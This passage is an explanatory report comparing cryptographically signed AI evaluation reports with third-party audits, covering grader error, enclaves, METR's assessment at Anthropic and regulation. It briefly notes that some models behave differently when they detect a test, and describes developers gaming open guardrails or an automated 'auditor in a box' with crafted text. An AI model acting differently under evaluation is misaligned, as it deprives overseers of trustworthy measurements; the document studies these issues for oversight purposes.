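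The calculation also assumes that the customer can recognise an altered transcript. If the evaluator changed a file after signing the report, the file's hash won't match the root. But the hash will match if the evaluator rewrote a reply before computing the root, so the customer needs something else to compare the reply with, such as the developer's own logs, a repeat of the prompt or a hash that the enclave made of the transcripts.

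The evaluator must not be able to choose or predict the sample. The customer can pick the transcript numbers, or both sides can derive them from a public lottery draw held after the root enters the log. A transcript that the evaluator cannot produce should count as a failure, because otherwise the evaluator could hide unfavorable transcripts by claiming to have lost them.

Customers usually can't open the transcripts when the prompts are secret. A regulator, the accreditation body or a second evaluator could open them under a confidentiality agreement, and might need security clearance for prompts about weapons. The developer should see only prompts that the evaluator is ready to retire.

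The customer can still supply the random numbers that select the transcripts. The inspector would open those transcripts and sign a short statement of how many matched the root and how many verdicts looked wrong. The customer would then have to trust the inspector about what the transcripts contain.

### Who could still be wrong or dishonest

Even if all eight checks pass, the customer relies on people and products that the checks do not cover.

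| Whom or what the customer trusts | Effect of a failure | How someone might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The evaluator signs invented results, or a thief signs with its key | A repeat of the test gives a different rate, or the evaluator finds a log entry it didn't make |
| Accreditor | It vouches for an incompetent evaluator, or one that the developer controls | Other testers keep failing to reproduce that evaluator's results |
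| Log operator | It hides a report, or shows different lists to different readers | Witnesses compare their saved roots |
| Chip maker | Someone with its keys produces attestations for software that never ran | A run on another maker's chips disagrees |
| Cloud provider | Someone with access to the machine breaks into the enclave and changes the result | A run in another company's data centre disagrees |
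| Proof software | A bug makes the verifier accept a false proof | A separately written verifier rejects the same proof |
| Grader | It misses violations or flags harmless replies, so the rate is wrong | A person rereads some of the replies |

Not every report depends on every row. A report with no enclave doesn't depend on a chip maker, and an evaluator that uses multiple-choice questions can grade them with just an answer key. One company can also appear in several rows, as Google did in the Gemini pilot, so the customer should count the organisations involved as well as the safeguards.

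The failures also differ in how easily an outsider could find them. Anyone can run a second verifier on an old proof, and witnesses can catch a dishonest log operator from their own records. A stolen chip key or a break-in at the data centre might leave no trace in the report.

Harmful files with valid signatures are a familiar problem in software. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 JavaScript packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted release systems. pnpm's rule flagged none of them, because their evidence of origin was as strong as usual. An intruder who took over an evaluator's reporting system could likewise sign false reports that pass the first three checks.

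For an ordinary evaluation report, the grader probably deserves the most attention, because it can be wrong without anyone intending it, whereas breaking an enclave takes skill and access.

### A report that passes every check and misleads

Suppose Model M gives forbidden help on 46 of the 1,000 prompts, a true rate of 4.6%. The grader catches 80% of violations and raises no false alarms, so it finds 36.8 on average. The evaluator signs a report of 37, or 3.7%. The signature, log entry and attestation are all valid, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that the grader computed its verdicts correctly. A customer with a limit of 4% would still approve the model, although its true rate is above that limit.

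The report's confidence interval, 2.7% to 5.1%, includes the true rate only because the grader's error was fairly small. If the 37 violations the grader reported had been only half of an actual 74, the true rate would have been 7.4%, far outside the interval.

A random sample may not reveal the problem either. The grader missed nine violations, so, as with nine altered transcripts, a sample of 59 has a 42% chance of including at least one, and the person reading it must still recognise the violation. It would be more efficient to have a second, stricter grader rank the 963 replies marked harmless, and then read the most suspicious ones. The evaluator could also measure its grader against human judgements and put the error rates in the report. A reader who knew that this grader missed 20% of violations could divide the reported 3.7% by 0.8 to estimate a true rate of about 4.6%.

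Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to get a model to show what it can do, can also mislead readers. In the example, the evaluator sent each prompt once, in plain words. A user determined to get forbidden help would reword the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or try a published jailbreak. The 3.7% may be an accurate rate for plain requests, but a customer can conclude little from it about determined users.

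The safeguards in the test may also differ from those in the customer's product. Suppose the customer's contract gives access to the model without the filter that blocked 212 requests in the test. If the model gave forbidden help on even one in ten of those requests, there would be about 21 more violations, for a rate of 5.8%. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, and no signature or proof can correct for that.

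People can easily mistake proof that a safety measure ran for proof that it worked. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system for proving that an AI agent's replies have passed through a guardrail, a program that screens them for harmful or false content. People who use someone else's agent online normally can't tell whether its developer runs the advertised guardrail.

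The developer loads a wrapper program containing an open-source guardrail into an enclave. The wrapper handles every message to and from the agent. The chip measures the wrapper and the guardrail before the developer adds the private agent. For each reply, the enclave produces an attestation that covers these measurements, the user's message and the reply.

The researchers then simulated a dishonest developer by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the reply itself in another 100. The checks caught every change. The enclave made replies and screening about a third slower. Creating an attestation took a tenth of a second, and checking one took five milliseconds.

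The guardrails were much less reliable than the proofs. Llama Guard 3, an open-weight model that screens for unsafe content, caught 54% of the unsafe content in the tests. A dishonest developer can also study an open-source guardrail and keep trying until harmful replies get through. For example, Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that shows users a valid proof along with false advice. They warn against interpreting or advertising the proof as a proof of safety.

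Their prototype reached Llama Guard 3 through another company's API, so the attestation could show that the program sent each message out for screening, but not which model screened it. An evaluator that calls an outside grader from inside an enclave would have the same problem.

Jin and colleagues recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community considers best practice. Evaluators could likewise choose graders with published error rates on similar prompts.

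### Whether people sign, and whether anyone checks

The habits of software developers give some idea of what to expect. Schorlemmer and colleagues measured four public registries in 2023.

| Registry | Contents | Signed | Signatures that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Docker Hub | Container images (software packed with everything it needs to run) | 1.0% | 100% |
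| Hugging Face | AI models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central requires signatures. PyPI had discouraged its old signing system since 2018 and dropped it in May 2023. Docker Hub's signing tool checked each signature when creating it, which explains the perfect score. On Hugging Face, people sign individual changes to a model, and the site doesn't publish the signers' keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own verification results.

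Signing rates changed with the registries' rules, but not visibly after the SolarWinds attack or the government guidance that followed it. If evaluators behave like software developers, a regulator that accepts only signed reports would probably increase signing more than a scandal over a forged report would.

Signing has become more common where it happens automatically. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of uploads that year had an attestation under its new system, which signs packages during publishing. In Santos-Grueiro's samples of regularly updated JavaScript packages, 51.4% of popular ones and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones had signed evidence of their origin.

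There is much less evidence that anyone checks signatures. When PyPI launched its new system in 2024, the popular installers pip and uv did not verify its attestations, according to *Attestations* (2024) by Trail of Bits, which helped build the system. The company acknowledged that attestations protect users only if someone verifies them. Docker reports that fewer than 0.05% of downloads from Docker Hub use its ten-year-old signature check, which users have to turn on themselves. The true share who check is probably higher, because some users have moved to newer tools. Docker plans to shut down the old service on 8 December 2026.

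Even experts often don't verify signatures. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) is based on interviews with 18 practitioners, many of them specialists in securing software. All 18 said their organisations signed their final products, but only three reported verifying signatures on components from outside. One engineer, whose team signs its code changes, said that if somebody stopped signing, "I don't think much would really happen."

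Part of the reason may be that checking is awkward. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 3,900 online discussions of problems with five modern signing systems. Verification was among the most common problems, along with configuration and command-line tools.

Users can't yet rely on AI assistants to check signatures. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested six models in 2,114 trials of installing research software. Some copies came with valid signatures or attestations, and others with ones from the wrong signer. The assistants opened a signature or similar file in only 16 trials, and never ran a command to verify one. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model tested at about $1 a trial, opened none. The task was only to install the software, so an explicit instruction to check might have changed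 the result.

*Nothing Breaks* (2026), a study of AI agents' real work, also found little checking. It examined 9,659 changes that agents had made to files that automate software releases, and only 23 mentioned a tool for verifying signatures. None of the 23 removed or weakened a check, and seven added one.

Shan concludes that the check has to be part of the program that runs the assistant. For evaluation reports, the website where people look up scores, such as a leaderboard or a regulator's register, could run the first six checks before listing a report and show the reason if one failed. Most readers would then rely on the website, but anyone who doubted it could download the report and repeat the checks.

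## Choosing between a signed report and a conventional third-party audit

The last two of the customer's eight checks, reading transcripts and judging the scope, need a person who understands the test. Auditors also do this kind of work, and they have access that no customer gets. The customer could therefore ask for an audit of Model M's developer instead of a signed report, or ask for both.

### What an auditor does

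An audit of the developer might go like this:

1. Scope: the auditor and the developer agree which claims, models and dates the audit will cover.
2. Access: they agree what the auditor may see, and what the developer may remove from the published report.
3. Documents: the auditor reads the safety policies, the test logs and the records of who approved the release.
4. Interviews: the auditor asks staff how the policies work in practice. An engineer might mention a second system prompt that no document lists.
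5. Tests: the auditor runs its own prompts or repeats some of the developer's.
6. Judgement: the auditor decides which evidence to believe and what is missing.
7. Opinion: the auditor states its conclusion and how confident it is.

In finance, liability gives people some reason to trust an auditor's opinion. Investors can sue a negligent auditor, and a regulator can fine the firm or bar it from new work. AI auditors are not yet licensed, so they cannot lose a licence for negligent work.

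AVERI, which also took part in the double-blind test of Gemini, sets out a detailed plan for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Auditors would use deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

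Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the developer's claims and examines risks across the company. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, for all leading developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 unfeasible for now.

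Most current work falls short even of AAL-1. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Assessments were one-off and done under confidential contracts, and some system cards did not name the evaluators.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

One of the deepest assessments so far examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

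METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. However, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

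METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

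Even so, METR told readers something they could not have learned from the public version of Anthropic's report. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. From its figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was literally true, and a signature on it would have passed every check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

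An earlier review also required judgement. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used a model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions.

The terms vary a lot between reviews. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what was withheld from readers. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. In its review of the February report, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed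 the review, but did not, and redacted nothing.

### The seven claims compared

The table assumes that the evaluator of Model M has used all the tools that suit each claim.

| Claim | Signed report | Third-party audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports it | A signature that readers can trace to the evaluator | The auditor's name and its own website |
| Which model | A hash, which an enclave or proof can tie to the replies | Deployment records and the developer's engineers |
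| Which test | Hashes and commitments that fix the prompts and code | A description of the methods |
| What the result was | A signature that fails after any edit | The auditor's own copy of the report |
| When | A timestamp or log entry | The dates that the auditor gives |
| Whether the test ran as described | An enclave, a proof or a repeat of the test | Test logs, interviews and the auditor's own tests |
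| Whether the test measures what matters | Nothing | Expert judgement |

The signed report gives readers better evidence on the first five claims. The comparison is closer on the sixth, because an enclave gives better evidence that the committed weights produced the replies, but an auditor can notice things that nobody thought to measure, such as a team that runs every test 27 times and keeps the best result. Readers need the auditor for the seventh claim.

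A report with only a plain signature does much worse than the table suggests, because readers must trust the evaluator for most of the claims, just as they must trust the auditor in an audit.

### Payment, secrecy, cost and time

Independence matters less for a proof than for an opinion. If Model M's developer proves its own result with a sound zero-knowledge proof, readers can rely on it as much as if a third party had made it. To judge an auditor's opinion, readers need to know who paid the auditor and whom it has close ties to, which they can't learn from a signature.

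METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still falls far short of the independence the law requires of accountants. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

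METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports at least twice this year, which is evidence that these ties have not made it uncritical. But Gyges is right about authority. Bot Mutiny reports that METR says its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Refusing payment does not remove that pressure.

Developers have started to set their own terms for evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team and named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine. Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025, the kind of relationship Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting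 periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. AVERI has ties to the industry too, since its donors include employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder.

An auditor sees confidential material and leaves it out of the report, so the developer has to trust the auditor and readers have to accept the gaps. An enclave keeps such material hidden from everyone and publishes only the result. That works for weights and prompts, but not for an interview with a worried engineer or for documents whose importance nobody knows until someone has read them.

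A signed report is much cheaper than a third-party audit. METR's staff time comes to about 27 person-weeks, or around $130,000 at $250,000 per person per year, before counting the hours of Anthropic's staff. Proving the 1,000 replies from Model M might cost $8 in computing. This comparison overstates the proof's advantage, because the proof covers much less than the audit and someone still has to design the test. Even so, a developer could afford to prove a result for every model it releases, whereas few could host auditors for eleven weeks each time.

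The audit is also slower. METR's review of the models that Anthropic had on 15 July came out on 5 November, 113 days later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change their systems constantly.

Everyone who checks a sound proof gets the same answer, but an audit is harder to repeat, even with the same evidence. METR's main analysis found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analytical choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Brinsa adds that the team was not unanimous about the conclusion. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. No cryptographic method can replace a guess like that, and a signature can at most stop METR from later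 denying that it made the guess.

### Failures that one method catches and the other misses

If someone changes 37 violations to 12 in a copy of the signed report, the signature check will fail, whereas an auditor would probably never see the copy. If Model M's developer quietly loosens a filter in May, an audit from March will not reveal the change, but a hash of the safeguards in use will no longer match the hash in the signed report. Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift.

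They also describe three mistakes that a signed report on one model cannot expose:

- **Looking at the best-behaved system.** The developer may use an internal model with fewer restrictions and wider permissions than Model M.
- **Testing the parts separately.** Model M may refuse a dangerous request in a chat but help with it when software splits the job into harmless-looking steps.
- **Checking the front door only.** The API may be secure while the servers that store the weights are not. A thief who copied the weights could run them without the safeguards.

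An auditor who looks at the whole company has a fair chance of finding all three. The auditor can also notice that the evaluator tested the wrong thing, such as single replies when most customers use Model M as an agent.

Neither method reliably finds hidden runs. A log shows only registered runs, and an auditor could search the developer's computing records for others only if the developer allowed it. In METR's case, there was a plan to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached a conclusion.

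### What signing could have done about Wirecard

If cryptography could replace trust in auditors, it should have been able to prevent the audit failure at Wirecard. In June 2020 the German payments company admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade.

The money was supposedly in trustee accounts, at one time in Singapore and later at two banks in the Philippines. The Philippine banks said that the documents in their names were false and that Wirecard was not their customer. The *Financial Times* reported that month that, for the Singapore accounts, EY had relied for years on papers and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee instead of asking the bank.

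If each bank had digitally signed its confirmations, EY would have detected a crude forgery when it checked the letter against the bank's public key. A corrupt employee with access to the bank's private key could still have signed a false letter. This is a real possibility, since one of the Philippine banks suspended a junior manager whose signature appeared on a document.

Signatures would not have made EY contact the bank in Singapore, and a letter or phone call could have exposed that part of the fraud without any cryptography. Signatures also would not have shown whether Wirecard's partners in Asia were doing the business described in the accounts. It took a special audit by KPMG, carried out after press reports of fraud, to raise that question officially. KPMG announced in April 2020 that it could not confirm the revenue from those partners.

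So signing would have blocked one method of deceiving EY, if EY had checked the signatures. An AI evaluator who copies the hash of Model M's weights from the developer's email makes much the same mistake as an auditor who accepts a client's screenshot of a bank balance, because both rely on evidence from the party they are examining.

Auditors have legal duties, and a regulator can punish them for failing to meet them. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its audits of Wirecard and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies of public interest. The penalty was small for a firm of EY's size, but someone who signs a false evaluation report may not have broken any specific rule.

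### Company accounts that carry both

Financial reporting uses electronic signatures and audit opinions together. Since 2018, Polish companies have had to prepare their annual accounts as electronic files and sign them electronically. The auditor writes a separate report and signs it with a qualified electronic signature, which identifies a person. An AI evaluator could use an electronic seal, the equivalent for organisations.

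The directors sign a company's accounts to take responsibility for the figures, and the auditor signs an opinion on them. The signatures can all be valid even if the auditor's opinion is that the accounts are badly wrong.

Listed companies in the EU publish their annual reports in a common electronic format called ESEF, with machine-readable labels on the main figures. ESEF does not require a digital signature, but auditors must give an opinion on whether the file follows the format, as well as auditing the numbers. Someone auditing an AI evaluation could similarly check whether the evaluator's machine-readable record matches the test it describes, including the fields for the system prompt and safeguards.

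### Audits with signatures added

An auditor can sign its opinion as easily as an evaluator signs a score. A public log makes the signature more useful, especially if the auditor registers the audit's scope there before starting work. If the developer later vetoed publication, the log would show an audit without a report. If the developer cut part of the work, readers could find the gap by comparing the report with the registered scope, even if the contract stopped the auditor from mentioning it. METR was free to disclose the dropped computing check, but another auditor might not be.

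Signed opinions could also expire automatically. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when their key assumptions no longer hold. The auditor could list the hashes of the weights, system prompt and safeguards that its opinion depends on. Software would compare them with the hashes of the deployed system and mark the opinion out of date if any differed. Someone would still have to confirm, for example with an enclave, that the developer reports the deployed system's hashes honestly.

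METR could have made a binding record of what Anthropic removed by printing a salted hash in place of each redacted passage. Evaluators can use the same kind of commitment for secret prompts. Forty redactions would have added only 1,280 bytes, and the hashes would not have revealed even the length of the passages.

A regulator could later demand the full report, with its salts, and check each passage against the published hash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should want to see the unredacted version. With commitments in place, Congress could confirm that nobody had softened the text since November. If Anthropic agreed that a single passage was no longer sensitive, METR could also reveal it and leave the other 39 sealed.

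Ordinary readers would gain less, because they would still have to rely on METR's judgement until someone opened the passages. Even then, a commitment would show only that a passage had not been changed, not that it was correct. The auditor should leave a copy of the salts with a neutral body in case the auditor loses its own. The contract would also have to permit the hashes. A developer has little reason to refuse on grounds of secrecy, though it may not want a permanent record of what it held back.

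The same method would help with the developer's own reports. If Anthropic had published a cryptographic commitment to the private version of its August report, a regulator could check in a few years whether the central estimate was just below 2.

The **"auditor in a box"** proposal would automate the checks that an auditor repeats. A human auditor with wide access first works out which questions matter and turns each into a regular check. An open-weight language model then runs the checks in a secure enclave, following a plan that lists the inputs, steps and permitted outputs and that both the developer and the auditor have signed. For Model M, the box could check every week whether the system prompt and safeguards in use match the tested ones, and answer yes or no. Each answer is one bit, so even a compromised box could leak only 52 bits a year, fewer than seven letters of ordinary text.

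If the box raises a false alarm, the developer can submit more evidence to it. A public list records every appeal, so anyone could see the rejected attempts of a developer that kept rewording its evidence until the box accepted it.

A working prototype exists, but the design has two serious weaknesses. Because the language model is open, the developer can practise on its own copy until it finds text that tricks the model into a favourable answer. The box can also check only the data it receives, so the developer could move the forbidden work to another system. Auditors would still have to return regularly to confirm that the box is connected to the real product and to look for new questions. The box could save them some visits, but it could not have conducted METR's interviews.

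### Which to ask for

When a developer cooperates, an audit is the better choice, especially for broad claims, because staff will tell auditors things that no outsider would have known to ask about. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that what AI companies publish about the danger of losing control of AI is too imprecise to verify or disprove. If so, there is no definite claim for a proof to establish. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Scientists would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could judge their reasoning for themselves. The published evidence would be well worth signing, because other people will quote it and build on it.

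A signed report is the better choice when a public claim is contested. Suppose that Model M's developer advertises a score on a public benchmark and a rival says the score is fake. If an auditor gave an opinion, the two sides could argue about whether to trust the auditor. A signed report with a proof, or with an attestation from a neutral data centre, would settle whether Model M gave those answers, but not whether the developer had trained it on the questions.

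Regulators should ask for both a signed report and a third-party audit. They can demand access, require developers to open cryptographic commitments, and punish false statements, but they need an auditor's judgement to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Signed and logged reports would make their files harder to tamper with and let them see which promised results never arrived. A regulator with a small staff could use software to check every report and reserve its auditors for the developers it is most worried about.

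Neither method works in its usual form between rival states, because each state would suspect the other's auditors of spying and could not rely on enclaves alone in the other's data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the 2025 survey, found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as inspections of data centres, could often substitute for them. Verification would then depend mainly on human inspectors, with cryptography to help them.

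Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed evidence that does not depend on attestations from inside the data centre. Measurements from outside are harder to fake in some ways. For example, sensors on the power supply could show roughly whether chips were training a model or answering requests. The lack of detail is an advantage when each side fears losing commercial secrets. Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined another option, which requires a data centre to prove what is in its chips' memory or that the memory has been erased. If inspectors filled a chip's memory with random numbers, it would have no room for a secret model.

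### What the law asks for

Few laws require an outside assessment of an advanced AI model. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their approach to safety and report how far they involved third-party evaluators, but it doesn't require them to involve any. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York City's rule is stricter but much narrower. Since 2023, it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have a recent independent bias audit and publish a summary of it.

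The EU's AI Act lets providers assess their own AI systems for high-risk uses such as loan decisions and social benefits. Fortune (2026) overstates the Act when it reports that these systems must go through an external conformity assessment. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need independent certification, such as many medical devices. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them but may also do this themselves. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions, for example if they can't find a qualified one.

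Brundage and colleagues read SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as not covering social harms such as emotional dependence, and the EU code as covering them only in part.

The AI Act requires the technical file for a high-risk system to include test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The provider must also sign a declaration, electronically or by hand, that the system complies. The Act does not require the test reports to be cryptographically signed, to include a hash of the model or to be entered in a public log. Authorities can demand the file, but customers normally can't, so the signatures are of little use to most relying parties. California's SB 53 has no comparable rule for test results.

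The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys US plans from state legislatures, Congress, the executive branch and industry. It warns that assessors still find it difficult to build tests that measure what they are meant to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. A law that required signed results from today's tests would give regulators reliable copies of numbers that may not mean much. Companies have also voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic has signed.

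### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to address the problem of who chooses and pays the auditor. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers who opted in would pay fees to fund the system, and the clearinghouse would assign their auditors.

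The proposal draws on crash tests, aircraft certification and the accredited auditors who check public companies' accounts. Its statement that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by developers or firms they selected is exaggerated. Academics test public models without permission, and government institutes have examined some models before release. But developers do choose almost everyone who gets deeper access.

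Neutral assignment would be an improvement because a developer could not reward a lenient auditor with more work, and an auditor that published harsh findings would still get its next job. It would not fully solve METR's problem, which is access rather than money. Unless a law compelled developers to open their records, an assigned auditor might still be unable to see the most informative evidence or to publish it.

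The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan, because a developer that expected bad findings could stay out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could put pressure on such a developer by requiring audits for the AI they buy, and that clearer rules on insurance could encourage insurers to ask for audits too. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

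Either body could also serve as the accreditor invented for the Model M example. It would already have to examine auditors and keep a list of those it had approved, so signing that list and issuing credentials would add little work. It could hold the salts for redacted passages and run the log in which auditors register the scope of their audits. Because it would assign every audit, it would know which reports were overdue.
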